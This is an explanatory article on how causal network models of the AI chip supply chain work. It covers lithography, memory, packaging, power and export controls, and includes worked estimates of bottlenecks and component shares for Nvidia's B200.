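# Causal network models of the AI compute supply chain and how they identify bottlenecks

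## The supply chain behind training compute and the idea of modelling it as a network

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to produce an AI model. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list it with data and algorithms as the three technical inputs to AI. They point out that, unlike the other two, it is physical, because it comes from machines made by very few suppliers. Working out how fast training compute can grow therefore requires some knowledge of lithography, memory chips, building sites and power lines.

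A causal network model is one way to organise that knowledge. The modeller draws each factor as a point, draws an arrow wherever a change in one factor would change another, and puts a number on each arrow to show how strong the effect is. The modeller can then work out how training compute would change if, say, the supply of memory doubled and nothing else did.

### From lithography machine to training run

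Far upstream of any AI company, the Dutch firm ASML builds the EUV tool, a 165-ton machine that prints the finest patterns on a chip with extreme-ultraviolet light. ASML is the only company that sells one. Nikon and Canon, the two other major lithography firms, have no working EUV product, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scores most stages of the chain on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, and EUV tools score 10,000, the value for a monopoly.

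Chip factories buy the tools, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all AI processors in its factories. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips and have TSMC manufacture them. The OECD cites a 2024 statement by TSMC's leadership that 99% of the world's AI accelerators (chips specialised for AI's arithmetic) use its technology. The factory builds circuits layer by layer on a blank silicon disc, using EUV tools to print the most demanding layers. The finished disc, called a logic wafer, is cut into dies, the small rectangles that do the arithmetic.

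A die needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so each AI chip also carries high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it. SK Hynix has somewhat more than half the market, and Samsung and Micron have most of the rest. Akimitsu puts the index at 4,174. HBM has been so scarce that large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the EUV tools to go in them, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Because memory factories use EUV tools too, ASML's output feeds two branches, logic and memory, which rejoin further down the chain, and a single line of boxes can't show this structure.

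TSMC's advanced packaging process, CoWoS, places the logic die and the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on a thin silicon layer full of wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced packaging, and that share alone contributes 8,100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration.

Packaging produces the finished AI chip, and measures of concentration at this stage depend on which chips are counted. The OECD puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI graphics processors at over 80%. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* also counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, and finds that Nvidia accounts for about half of all AI chips sold and over 66% of the computing capacity in use.

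Manufacturers then mount the chips in servers, together with ordinary processors, storage and the links between them. Data centres house the servers and add network switches, cooling and power equipment. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, up from 63% in early 2024. But none of the five is nearly as dominant as TSMC, and Akimitsu's index for cloud services is only 1,410. OpenAI's Stargate Abilene data centre will cost about $32 billion, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The largest known data centre in late 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

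Electricity is the last physical input. Epoch AI calculates that running every AI chip sold up to 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, after multiplying the chips' rated draw by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling. No single firm dominates supply, so the market-share index is of little use at this stage, where the difficulty is delay. Akimitsu reports that a typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years for a grid connection, up from under two years in 2008. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a company can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years.

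Once the chips, building and power are in place, a developer can run the training job, which uses tens of thousands of chips or more for weeks or months. The largest training run known as of mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

### Nodes, arrows and units

In a network model, each factor in this chain is a *node*. A usable node has a unit and a date, such as "HBM stacks shipped in 2025" rather than just "memory". An *arrow* from one node to another represents a claim that the first affects the second. For example, an arrow from HBM output to AI chip output means that if memory makers had shipped more stacks, more finished chips would have followed. Seeing the two rise together isn't enough to establish this, because a boom in demand could have raised both.

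The number on an arrow is usually an *elasticity*, the percentage change in the output when one input rises by one percent and the other inputs stay fixed. In late 2025, according to Epoch AI, HBM was "perhaps the most binding constraint" on AI chip production. If that is right, one percent more HBM would have allowed up to one percent more chips, an elasticity close to one, while one percent more logic wafers would have added almost no chips without more memory. HBM would then have been the *binding constraint*, or bottleneck, meaning the factor whose expansion would have raised the outcome at that moment.

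Logic wafers, by contrast, had *slack*, meaning capacity that was not limiting the outcome. The term applies only loosely, because TSMC's leading-edge lines were busy. But the four largest American designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI reasons that they could have outbid phone and PC makers for more. They couldn't do the same with HBM, because almost all of it already goes into AI chips.

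Prices have elasticities as well, and the two kinds are easy to confuse. Akimitsu applies to this chain the standard economic result that the elasticity of a product's unit cost with respect to an input's price equals that input's share of the cost. HBM made up about two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips at the end of 2025, so a 10% rise in its price would add between 6% and 7% to that cost. Gallium is a negligible part of the cost of a chip, so doubling its price would have little effect downstream, but a factory that needs gallium and cannot get any makes no chips. An input with a small cost share can therefore still become a bottleneck.

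Some nodes are stocks and others are flows. A *stock* is the amount that exists at a moment, such as all the AI chips in place at the end of 2025, and a *flow* is the amount added over a period, such as the chips installed during that year. The two can grow at different rates. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while the amount newly installed was 2.7 times the amount installed in 2024. If no chips were retired, a tripled stock means that the chips added in 2025 had twice the computing power of all those running at the start of the year. Using the stock's growth rate for a node that represents yearly output would overstate how much output grew.

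Both figures need a unit that works across different chips, usually the *H100-equivalent*, which counts chips by their computing power relative to one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The world's AI compute has reached 17.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The unit is based on chips' specifications, so two chips with the same score can perform differently on real work.

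Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations. *Effective compute* accounts for this by multiplying physical training compute by the gain from better algorithms. If a new training method halves the operations needed for a given result, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations with that method counts as 10²⁷ operations of effective compute, measured against the old method.

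### Why one trend is not enough

The simplest way to forecast training compute is to extrapolate its past growth, which has been steady. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×.

The world's supply of computing power is growing more slowly than that. The combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5× a year since 2024, which is a doubling every nine months. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You published this estimate in October 2026 among Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT, the rate was about 6×. There are hints of a further slowdown since 2024, but Epoch AI notes that they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. (The Stanford HAI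 report gives 3.3× a year for total capacity. That figure describes the stock, and it runs from 2022, so it includes the surge.)

If both rates held, the largest training run's share of the world's new chips would double every year. If that share were one percent today, it would reach 100 percent in less than seven years. One of the two rates has to change before then, and neither chart on its own shows which one or when.

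Epoch AI attributes the growth in training compute to three things: more chips working in parallel, better chips, and longer training runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the number of chips in leading systems grew 1.6× a year and performance per chip grew another 1.6×, or about 2.5× together. Training runs have also become about 1.4× longer each year, but beyond about nine months a longer run stops making economic sense, because a developer who waits can start later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI expects frontier models to reach that limit around 2027, with an interval of 2025 to 2029. Without longer runs, compute growth of 5× a year would fall to about 3.6×. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster, but that would depend on whether chipmakers could supply them.

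A similar limit applies to the labs that train the largest models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the industry as a whole. A company can outgrow the industry while its share of total computing power is modest, but once that share is large, its growth has to slow towards the industry's rate.

ASML, at the top of the chain, put its 2026 capacity at around 65 low-NA EUV tools (the standard type) in its second-quarter results and planned to add 30% for 2027, which would make about 85 (ASML, 2026). *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that a further 30% may follow in 2028. The company said in October that even this would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

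EUV capacity is due to grow 1.3× a year, while the computing power of the chips sold at the other end of the supply chain has been growing 2.5× a year. Several factors help explain the gap. The first figure is for new machines, and those already in factories keep working. ASML's newer tools also process more wafers than its older ones. Chip designers get more computing power out of each chip. For example, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total computing power doubled because more of them were of a stronger type. AI chips can also use wafers that would otherwise go to phones and PCs.

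That last source of growth can run out, and it does so at different times in different parts of the chain. The four big designers' share of leading-edge logic is about a ninth, so it could in principle still rise several times over. Epoch AI found that in packaging and HBM they already took more than 90% of world supply by value in 2025. Nearly all further growth there has to come from new factories. The main argument for modelling the chain piece by piece is that a forecaster who extends the trend in chip sales combines these cases and can't tell how much of the past growth came from a source that is nearly used up.

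### Earlier models

Much of this work starts from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, usually called "biological anchors". Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then projected three trends separately: the price of computation, the most anyone would spend on a single training run, and progress in algorithms. Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model, also for Open Philanthropy, linked such trends. In Davidson's model, investment pays for hardware and software research that makes AI more capable, and AI then takes over part of that research, which speeds up the next round. Neither model included wafers or memory stacks. In 2025 Romeo Dean's compute forecast for the scenario *AI 2027* split the growth of AI compute into the number of chips made and the performance of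 each. In 2026 Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* went a level deeper by converting chip production into the wafers, packaging and HBM it uses and comparing each with world supply. The network models of the same period put elasticities on the links between quantities like these, so a forecaster can change one node, such as the number of EUV tools ASML ships in 2028, and follow the effect through to training compute.

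## Drawing the network: the outcome, the factors and the arrows

A modeller first chooses the outcome that the network should explain, which sits at the end of the chain. "AI compute" can mean the computing power of the chips made in a year, the computing power of all installed chips, the number of operations in the largest single training run, or effective compute. An upstream change affects these four quantities by different amounts, so a factor that limits one may hardly matter for another.

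### Choosing the outcome

If chipmakers had produced one percent more AI chips in 2025, yearly output would have been one percent higher. The stock of chips at the end of the year would have been only about two-thirds of a percent higher, because a third of it dated from earlier years. The largest training run might not have changed. Its size depends on how many chips one developer puts on one job and for how long, and the developer could have used the extra chips to serve customers.

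The stock can also be counted as chips sold or chips running. Designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number in operation at about 16 million, assuming a chip takes one quarter to get from sale to use. If it takes two quarters, the figure is 12 million. Training uses only running chips, so a model of it needs a node for installation.

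One training run uses very little of that stock. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second at peak. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that developers achieve roughly 15% to 35% of that peak during the main phase of training. At those rates, 16 million H100-equivalents could have done all of Grok 4's training in 1 to 2.5 days.

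OpenAI's spending suggests a similarly small share. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, and about half of its compute that year went to research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs, the ones that produce a released model, took 9.6% of its R&D compute spending in 2024. Multiplying these figures gives 0.5% to 0.7% of the world's running compute for all of OpenAI's final runs together. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two different years and treats a share of spending as a share of computing operations. Final runs also took a larger share of R&D compute spending at two smaller Chinese developers, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

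Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, report much larger shares, but with a different denominator. They divide the compute of each year's largest training run by the compute used to train all the released models in a database. GPT-3 accounted for 46% of that total in 2020, and Google's Minerva for 15% in 2022. Their forecast starts from a range of 5% to 50%, so the size of the largest run could vary tenfold for the same total. They also assume that 40% of all AI compute goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, which looks far too high compared with the spending figures from OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai.

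The largest run and the stock can even diverge. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used to raise training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT but did not do so for GPT-5, even though companies kept building data centres. A network that ends in the largest run therefore needs a node for how the developer divides its compute. It may also need one for the capacity of a single site. Epoch AI finds that the record for single-site capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3× a year, which is faster than the growth in chip sales.

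If the outcome is effective compute, chips affect it through both training and experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) has separate terms for training compute, experiment compute, and an algorithmic multiplier that turns training compute into effective compute. Experiments raise the multiplier, so the inputs now include the 90% of OpenAI's R&D spending that would be irrelevant if the outcome were the size of the final training run.

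The unit matters too. In November 2026, Jason Li estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit operations grew 2.6× (listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*). The larger figure comes from an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips, so faster memory can raise the index even if the number of H100-equivalents stays the same.

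Yearly chip output is probably the best final outcome for a network meant to find manufacturing bottlenecks, because physical inputs determine it with few decisions in between. A forecaster who needs to estimate the size of the largest training run can extend the network from there, but has to use a wide range for the share of compute that goes to that run.

### Choosing the factors

Two factors deserve separate nodes if one can run short while the other does not. This happened with memory and logic in late 2025, when HBM, but not logic wafers, held back chip production. The supplies also grow at different rates. According to the estimates in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components, the HBM market nearly doubled in value from 2024 to 2025, while the number of leading-edge wafers grew by about half. A single "components" node would have shown a growth rate somewhere in between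 and hidden the difference.

Separate nodes also matter when the product changes. An H100 carries 80 gigabytes of HBM, and Nvidia's later B300 carries 288. If Nvidia replaced every H100 with a B300, it would ship the same number of chips but need 3.6 times as much HBM. For this reason, Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* warns that chip counts alone don't show which parts of the supply chain limit production.

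Merging two products into one node makes sense when a supplier can switch capacity between them within the model's time step. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026), by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, distinguishes two kinds of rivalry between chips. Two chips have "unit" rivalry if they use the identical part, and "capacity" rivalry if they use different parts made mostly on the same equipment. TSMC's 4-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes share 85% to 90% of their tools, so one node for leading-edge logic is a fair simplification in a model with yearly steps. In a quarterly model, it would make switching look easier than it is, because TSMC plans its production well in advance.

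Each extra node also needs data, which are scarcer for narrower nodes. Epoch AI has no direct figures for HBM buyers other than the four American designers, so it subtracts the designers' estimated use from estimated supply and calls the remainder "Other". According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, that remainder can include untracked buyers, unused capacity, parts in storage and error. The *FAQ* gives the remainder as about 38% of supply for the last quarter of 2024, while the methodology gives 36%.

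A factor that the modeller leaves out can't appear as a bottleneck, whatever numbers go on the arrows. For example, a sketch that goes straight from wafers to finished chips can't show a shortage of memory or packaging. Epoch AI's component data cover logic, memory and packaging, but exclude networking, cooling, power equipment and land. They can support the finding that memory limited *chip production* in late 2025, but not that it limited *running compute*, because a shortage of transformers wouldn't appear in them.

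Sometimes omitting a factor settles a theoretical question in advance. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* makes algorithmic progress depend on experimental compute and leaves out research labour. As the paper notes, this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers speed up progress without more chips. By contrast, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start with a small network of labour, algorithms, training compute and AI capabilities, then add data, experimental compute and the compute for running AI researchers, so that a shortage of any of these can weaken the self-improvement loop.

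A sensible rule is to include any factor that might become a bottleneck before the forecast ends, even if it has plenty of spare capacity today. Including a factor that never becomes a bottleneck does not distort the result.

### What the arrows stand for

Some arrows are *accounting links*, which hold by arithmetic. For example, a wafer with room for 60 dies yields about 40 packaged dies if 70% of the dies work and 95% of those survive packaging. The modeller needs good estimates of the yields but no theory of how anyone behaves.

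Accounting links are easy to misread, because the arithmetic works in both directions. Epoch AI works back from the chips that designers sold to the wafers needed to make them. The same formula also gives chips from wafers, but more wafers would produce more chips only if memory and packaging were available for the extra dies.

*Causal links* describe how one factor changes another, often through somebody's decision and often after a delay. For example, orders for chips lead to new factories, but only if the manufacturer believes the orders will last. Even then, a chip factory typically takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Such an arrow needs both a strength and a delay, as well as evidence about how companies have responded in the past.

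*Allocation links* describe who gets a scarce input. They differ from other links because the shares must add up to the supply, so more for one buyer means less for the others. IFP sets out three conditions under which making chips for China reduces the number for American customers: the two sets of chips share an input, that input is scarce, and the suppliers would otherwise have used it for American orders.

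IFP applies this to Nvidia's H200, which the US government agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell to China. The H200 and the more powerful B200 use the same type of memory stack. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and a B200 has 192, so the memory in four H200s is enough for about three B200s. IFP estimates that making 100,000 H200s could delay roughly 75,000 B200s, and that each H200 exported would deprive American customers of 1.7 times its own processing performance. These estimates assume that memory makers cannot increase their output at all. For H200s already in a warehouse, IFP finds only weak evidence of any loss to American buyers. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, and nobody can reuse the memory in a finished H200 for a B200.

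### What makes the network causal

Many supply-chain diagrams have arrows but are not causal models. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), the nodes are organisations and an arrow runs from a supplier to its customer. Such a map can show that Nvidia depends on TSMC, but not how many chips Nvidia would lose if TSMC's output fell by a tenth.

Cunningham and colleagues define their arrows more strictly. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first is an input to producing the second. The arrow's strength is the elasticity of the second variable with respect to the first, and a modeller can follow a change through the graph by multiplying the elasticities along the path.

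Correlations cannot replace these numbers. Wafer, HBM and chip output all rose steeply from 2024 to 2025 because demand for AI pushed up all three. A forecaster who fitted a line to chip and wafer output would find a strong relationship, even though wafers did not limit chip production.

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did much to formalise causal graphs, gave a simple method for separating the effect of setting a variable from what can be learned by observing it. A modeller who *observes* that HBM output is high also learns something about demand, because high demand is one reason for high output. To *set* HBM output, the modeller deletes every arrow that leads into that node, fixes its value and recalculates only what lies downstream. A causal model has to give a definite prediction of what happens when a variable is set, and that prediction can turn out to be wrong.

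### Stocks, flows and loops

A flow adds to a stock over time, so it helps to draw this link differently from ordinary cause and effect. Cunningham and colleagues use a plain arrow where one variable affects another at the same moment and a triangle where a flow accumulates into a stock. In a chip model, an arrow might run from HBM shipments to chip output, and a triangle from chip output to installed chips. The triangle means that this year's stock equals last year's stock plus the chips installed, minus the chips retired.

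Many of the interesting relationships are circular. More compute makes AI more capable, better AI brings in more revenue, and revenue pays for more compute. If this loop is drawn without dates, compute becomes a cause of itself, and the modeller cannot tell where to start calculating. The modeller solves this by giving each node a separate copy for each year, so that every path runs forward in time. Compute in 2026 affects revenue in 2026, which affects the orders that companies place that year, which affect compute in 2027 and later.

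The dates also prevent the model from showing a shortage easing too early. If chipmakers respond to a 2026 shortage by starting new factories, the arrow from that decision must point to supply in 2029 or later, because construction takes three years. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that a developer can still grow in the meantime by taking chips from others. This is an allocation link, with a much shorter delay.

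A shorter time step shows more detail but requires more precise data. The four American designers used 87% of TSMC's packaging capacity in 2025, which looks like modest slack. Epoch AI estimates 99% for the first quarter and 83% to 86% for the others, so a yearly model would miss a few months in which packaging was nearly full. But quarterly figures depend on when the model assumes each part was used. Epoch AI's pages give 10, 12 and 16 weeks for the gap between making a logic wafer and selling the chip. A 16-week gap would put the wafer's production more than a quarter before the chip's sale.

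### One intervention: the HBM controls of December 2024

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted sales of HBM to China. The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but exporters did not have to comply with the HBM part until 31 December. From then on, sales to Chinese companies needed a licence that the bureau would normally refuse. In the network, this intervention nearly closes the allocation link from memory makers to Chinese buyers.

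The announcement of the controls at first increased Chinese purchases of memory. Chinese companies had four weeks to buy before the controls began, and AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* reports that Huawei and others stockpiled 7 million Samsung stacks in that time. Epoch AI values such a purchase at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. Huawei's Ascend 910B processor uses four stacks, so 7 million stacks would be enough for 1.75 million processors. The modeller therefore needs an arrow from the *announcement* to Chinese purchases, and a stock of memory in China that delays any fall in Chinese chip output.

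Epoch AI's estimates, in billions of dollars, show how the market changed. The amounts for other buyers are the total minus the four designers' amounts.

| | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | All of 2024 | All of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World HBM supply | 7.5 | 6.5 | 18.4 | 35.1 |
| Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon | 4.85 | 5.56 | 12.1 | 31.5 |
| Other buyers | 2.65 | 0.94 | 6.3 | 3.6 |

Other buyers cut their purchases by $1.7 billion between the two quarters, and the four American designers bought only $0.7 billion more. The designers' share rose from 64% to 85%, partly because the market shrank.

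More memory also did not immediately lead to more chips, because the four designers were already using 98% of TSMC's packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the next. With so little spare capacity, extra HBM could be stored or used to put more memory in each chip, but it could add few chips. The controls could affect American chip output only from the second quarter of 2025, when the packaging shortage eased.

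Other details weaken the path further. If the stacks sold to China in December were mostly HBM2e, as Epoch AI assumes, they were an older type than the HBM3e in Nvidia's newest chips. Chinese buyers and American designers were then competing for Samsung's production capacity, and Samsung would have had to change what it made before the American designers could benefit. The HBM item in the rule also does not cover memory already packaged with a processor. Around that time, Nvidia was selling about 350,000 H20s a quarter, a processor it had designed for China. Epoch AI counts their memory as Nvidia's, so a rise in the American designers' share is not quite the same as a rise in American supply.

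The harder problem is that American demand was growing anyway. The four designers' purchases rose by $19.4 billion from 2024 to 2025. Epoch AI attributes the shift in the market to both the collapse in Chinese demand and the American boom, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed. Two simple assumptions give a range. If, without the controls, other buyers would have spent the same in 2025 as in 2024, the controls freed $2.7 billion of HBM, or 14% of the designers' increase. If those buyers would have kept their 34% share of a growing market, the controls freed $8.4 billion, or 43%. The lower figure falls to about $1.2 billion if the 2024 total excludes the December stockpile, which the controls caused.

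On these assumptions, growth in world supply accounts for more than half of the designers' increase. The freed memory equals 4% to 27% of the HBM they used in 2025. The effect on their chip output was probably smaller in percentage terms, since packaging limited output in the first quarter and Nvidia could have made fewer of the chips that need the most memory. If the outcome is *world* chip output, the modeller also has to subtract the chips that Chinese companies could no longer make.

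The evidence for the stockpiling effect is the strongest, because an American boom would not explain a rush of Chinese buying just before the deadline. The fall in the following quarter is harder to interpret, because Chinese buyers had just stocked up and some of them might have bought less even without the controls. American designers could also have outbid them, though this fits poorly with a quarter in which total sales fell by $1 billion. Epoch AI has less confidence in its quarterly totals than in its annual ones, but it cites reports that HBM shipments fell that quarter.

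Prices by type of memory would help to separate the remaining effects of the controls from those of the American boom. Shutting out Chinese buyers should lower the price of HBM, while an American boom should raise it. The controls should also have reduced demand most for the older HBM2e, while the boom raised demand for HBM3e. Epoch AI uses a price for each generation to convert gigabytes into dollars, but those prices come from analysts' estimates, and its supply figures combine all generations.

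## Filling in the physical links from chips back to wafers, memory and packaging

The arrows from wafers, memory and packaging to finished chips are accounting links, so a modeller can fill them in with arithmetic. Finding the numbers is harder, because Nvidia doesn't publish its sales of each chip, TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, and the memory makers give only scattered figures for their HBM revenue.

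Epoch AI published two sets of estimates in 2026 to work around these gaps. The first, by Venkat Somala, came out on 12 March and gives one figure per component for all of 2025. The second, *AI Chip Components*, followed in the spring and covers each quarter of 2024 and 2025. By late November, Epoch AI had not extended it into 2026.

Both sets start from sales and work backwards. The modeller estimates how many chips of each type Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon sold, adds chips and parts still in stock, and works out when manufacturers used the components. The modeller then calculates how many wafers and packages and how much memory the chips required. Dividing each total by the world's supply over the same months gives the four designers' share.

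### Estimating sales and stocks

Nvidia reports its revenue from data-centre computing every quarter, and its executives give a rough idea of how much comes from each generation of chips. Epoch AI splits the revenue accordingly and divides each part by an estimated price per chip. It assumes a price of $33,000 to $42,000 for the B200, which Nvidia mostly sells inside larger systems. It estimates that Nvidia had sold 1.6 million B200s by October 2025, for roughly $60 billion.

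Counting Google's chips takes a longer calculation, because Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom and publishes no volumes. Broadcom had almost exactly $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. About 65% of that came from custom processors, and Google probably accounted for 90% of those, so it spent around $12 billion. To convert that spending into a number of chips, Epoch AI estimates the price of each TPU by adding up what it costs Broadcom to make and assuming a gross margin of about 60%, so a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Amazon's chips are easier to count, since the company announced in February 2026 that over 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips had "landed".

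Sales figures leave out the components in unsold chips. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, and Epoch AI attributes 70% to 80% of it to AI processors. Companies value inventory at cost, so dividing by the production cost of one chip gives a number of chips. A finished chip has a logic die, memory and packaging, but an unfinished one may have only the die. The March estimates assume that half the unfinished chips had received their memory and packaging. The later estimates assume 70%, because a chip spends more than two-thirds of its time as unfinished stock in packaging, assembly and testing.

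American export controls also left Nvidia with H20s that it couldn't sell. Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of them, or 600,000 to 700,000 chips at the estimated production cost. Independent reports gave the same range, providing one of the few direct checks on the cost estimates.

### Measuring supply over the right months

A chip sold in January contains parts that factories made the year before. In the March estimates, the logic die is produced about 16 weeks before the sale, and the memory and packaging about 8 weeks before. Chips sold in 2025 therefore used wafers from roughly September 2024 to August 2025, and memory and packaging from November 2024 to November 2025. Supply was growing fast, so using calendar 2025 figures would have overstated the supply available to make those chips.

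Epoch AI estimates the number of logic wafers from the revenue TSMC publishes for each generation of its manufacturing process. It divides this revenue by a price per wafer, about $20,000 for the 3-nanometre process and $17,500 for the 5-nanometre one. TSMC's 3-nanometre revenue of $8.0 billion in the last quarter of 2025 therefore implies 400,000 wafers. Epoch AI then divides by TSMC's share of world capacity, about 90%, to include other manufacturers. For the 2025 production window, it estimates 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers.

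That estimate approximates the period's output by adding a third of 2024's production to two-thirds of 2025's. Applied to the later quarterly figures, the same weights give 3.38 million wafers, while adding up the quarters in the window gives 3.44 million, so the approximation introduces little error. The assumed wafer price matters somewhat more. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 are 4% to 13% higher than the research firm SemiAnalysis's direct estimates of TSMC's 3-nanometre output, perhaps because some customers pay more than $20,000 per wafer.

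For HBM, the memory maker Micron estimated the world market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that sales rose through the year and gets about $31.6 billion for the window. The quarterly version divides a supplier's HBM revenue by its share of the market. SK Hynix, for instance, disclosed that HBM made up 40% of its revenue from DRAM, the broader class of memory chips, in the last quarter of 2024. The quarterly figures sum to nearly $33 billion over the same window, about 4% more.

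The estimate of packaging supply has the weakest evidence. The trade sources SemiWiki and TrendForce put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI interpolates linearly between these figures and sums the monthly values to get 580,000 to 625,000 wafers for the window. However, TSMC probably added capacity in jumps as it finished new production lines, and those lines can run below capacity.

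The quarterly version shortens the lag for logic to 10 weeks. Epoch AI now counts a wafer when TSMC completes it, because TSMC's revenue figures also include it at that point. With this lag, about 77% of the wafers for a quarter's chip sales fall in the previous quarter and 23% in the same quarter. Wafer supply for chips sold in 2025 would be 3.64 million, 6% more than with a 16-week lag.

Neither lag accounts for wafers held in storage before packaging. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes how Nvidia ordered H100 wafers well before it could get them packaged. TSMC kept them, almost finished, in a "die bank" and would record the revenue only after completing them. Counting wafers at completion keeps chip demand consistent with TSMC's accounts, but it records the use of the factory later than it happened. To work out when a wafer shortage would reduce chip output,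 a modeller also needs to know the size of the die bank.

### From 1.6 million B200s to wafers, packages and gigabytes

Each B200 has two logic dies of about 800 square millimetres and eight stacks of HBM totalling 192 gigabytes. Epoch AI assumes that 40% to 70% of the dies on a wafer work, most likely 60%, and that 65% to 95% of packages survive, with a midpoint of 80%.

Packaging is the easiest place to begin, because a failed package also wastes the dies and memory inside it. At a packaging yield of 80%, TSMC has to start 2 million packages to finish 1.6 million B200s. Those packages need 4 million working dies and 384 million gigabytes of memory, of which 77 million gigabytes are scrapped.

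The next quantity is the number of dies on a wafer. A wafer is 300 millimetres across and loses 3 millimetres all round the edge, which leaves a usable diameter *d* of 294. For dies of area *A*, a standard approximation for the number of whole dies is

N ≈ πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the rim. For an 800-square-millimetre die, this gives 84.9 − 23.1, or about 62 dies per wafer. If 60% of them work, a wafer yields 37 good dies, and 4 million good dies require about 108,000 wafers.

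A packaging wafer holds fewer units because each unit also carries memory. A lithography tool can print an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, so a B200 die is probably about 26 by 31. Epoch AI allows 11 by 11 millimetres for each HBM stack. Two dies in the middle with four stacks along each side take up roughly 52 by 53 millimetres, and about 16 of these packages fit on a wafer. The 2 million packages therefore need 125,000 packaging wafers.

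| Component | Needed for 1.6 million B200s | World supply in the 2025 window | Share of supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 108,000 | 3.2 to 3.5 million | about 3% |
| Packaging wafers | 125,000 | 580,000 to 625,000 | 20% to 22% |
| HBM, at $15 per gigabyte | $5.8 billion | $31.6 billion | 18% |

The shares are approximate because Nvidia sold the first B200s in late 2024, but the chip's share of the world's packaging and memory is about six times its share of the world's logic wafers.

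The die count is consistent with a separate cost estimate. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the two dies at $900, and a pair costs $914 if a $17,000 wafer yields 37 good dies. The packaging figures fit less well. At $17,000 per packaging wafer, the estimated packaging cost of $1,100 implies 15 or 16 working packages from each wafer, but 16 packages at a yield of 80% leave only 13. The actual yield may be higher than the 80% midpoint. The $1,100 also comes from dividing up TSMC's packaging revenue rather than from the chip's layout, so the figures would match exactly only by coincidence.

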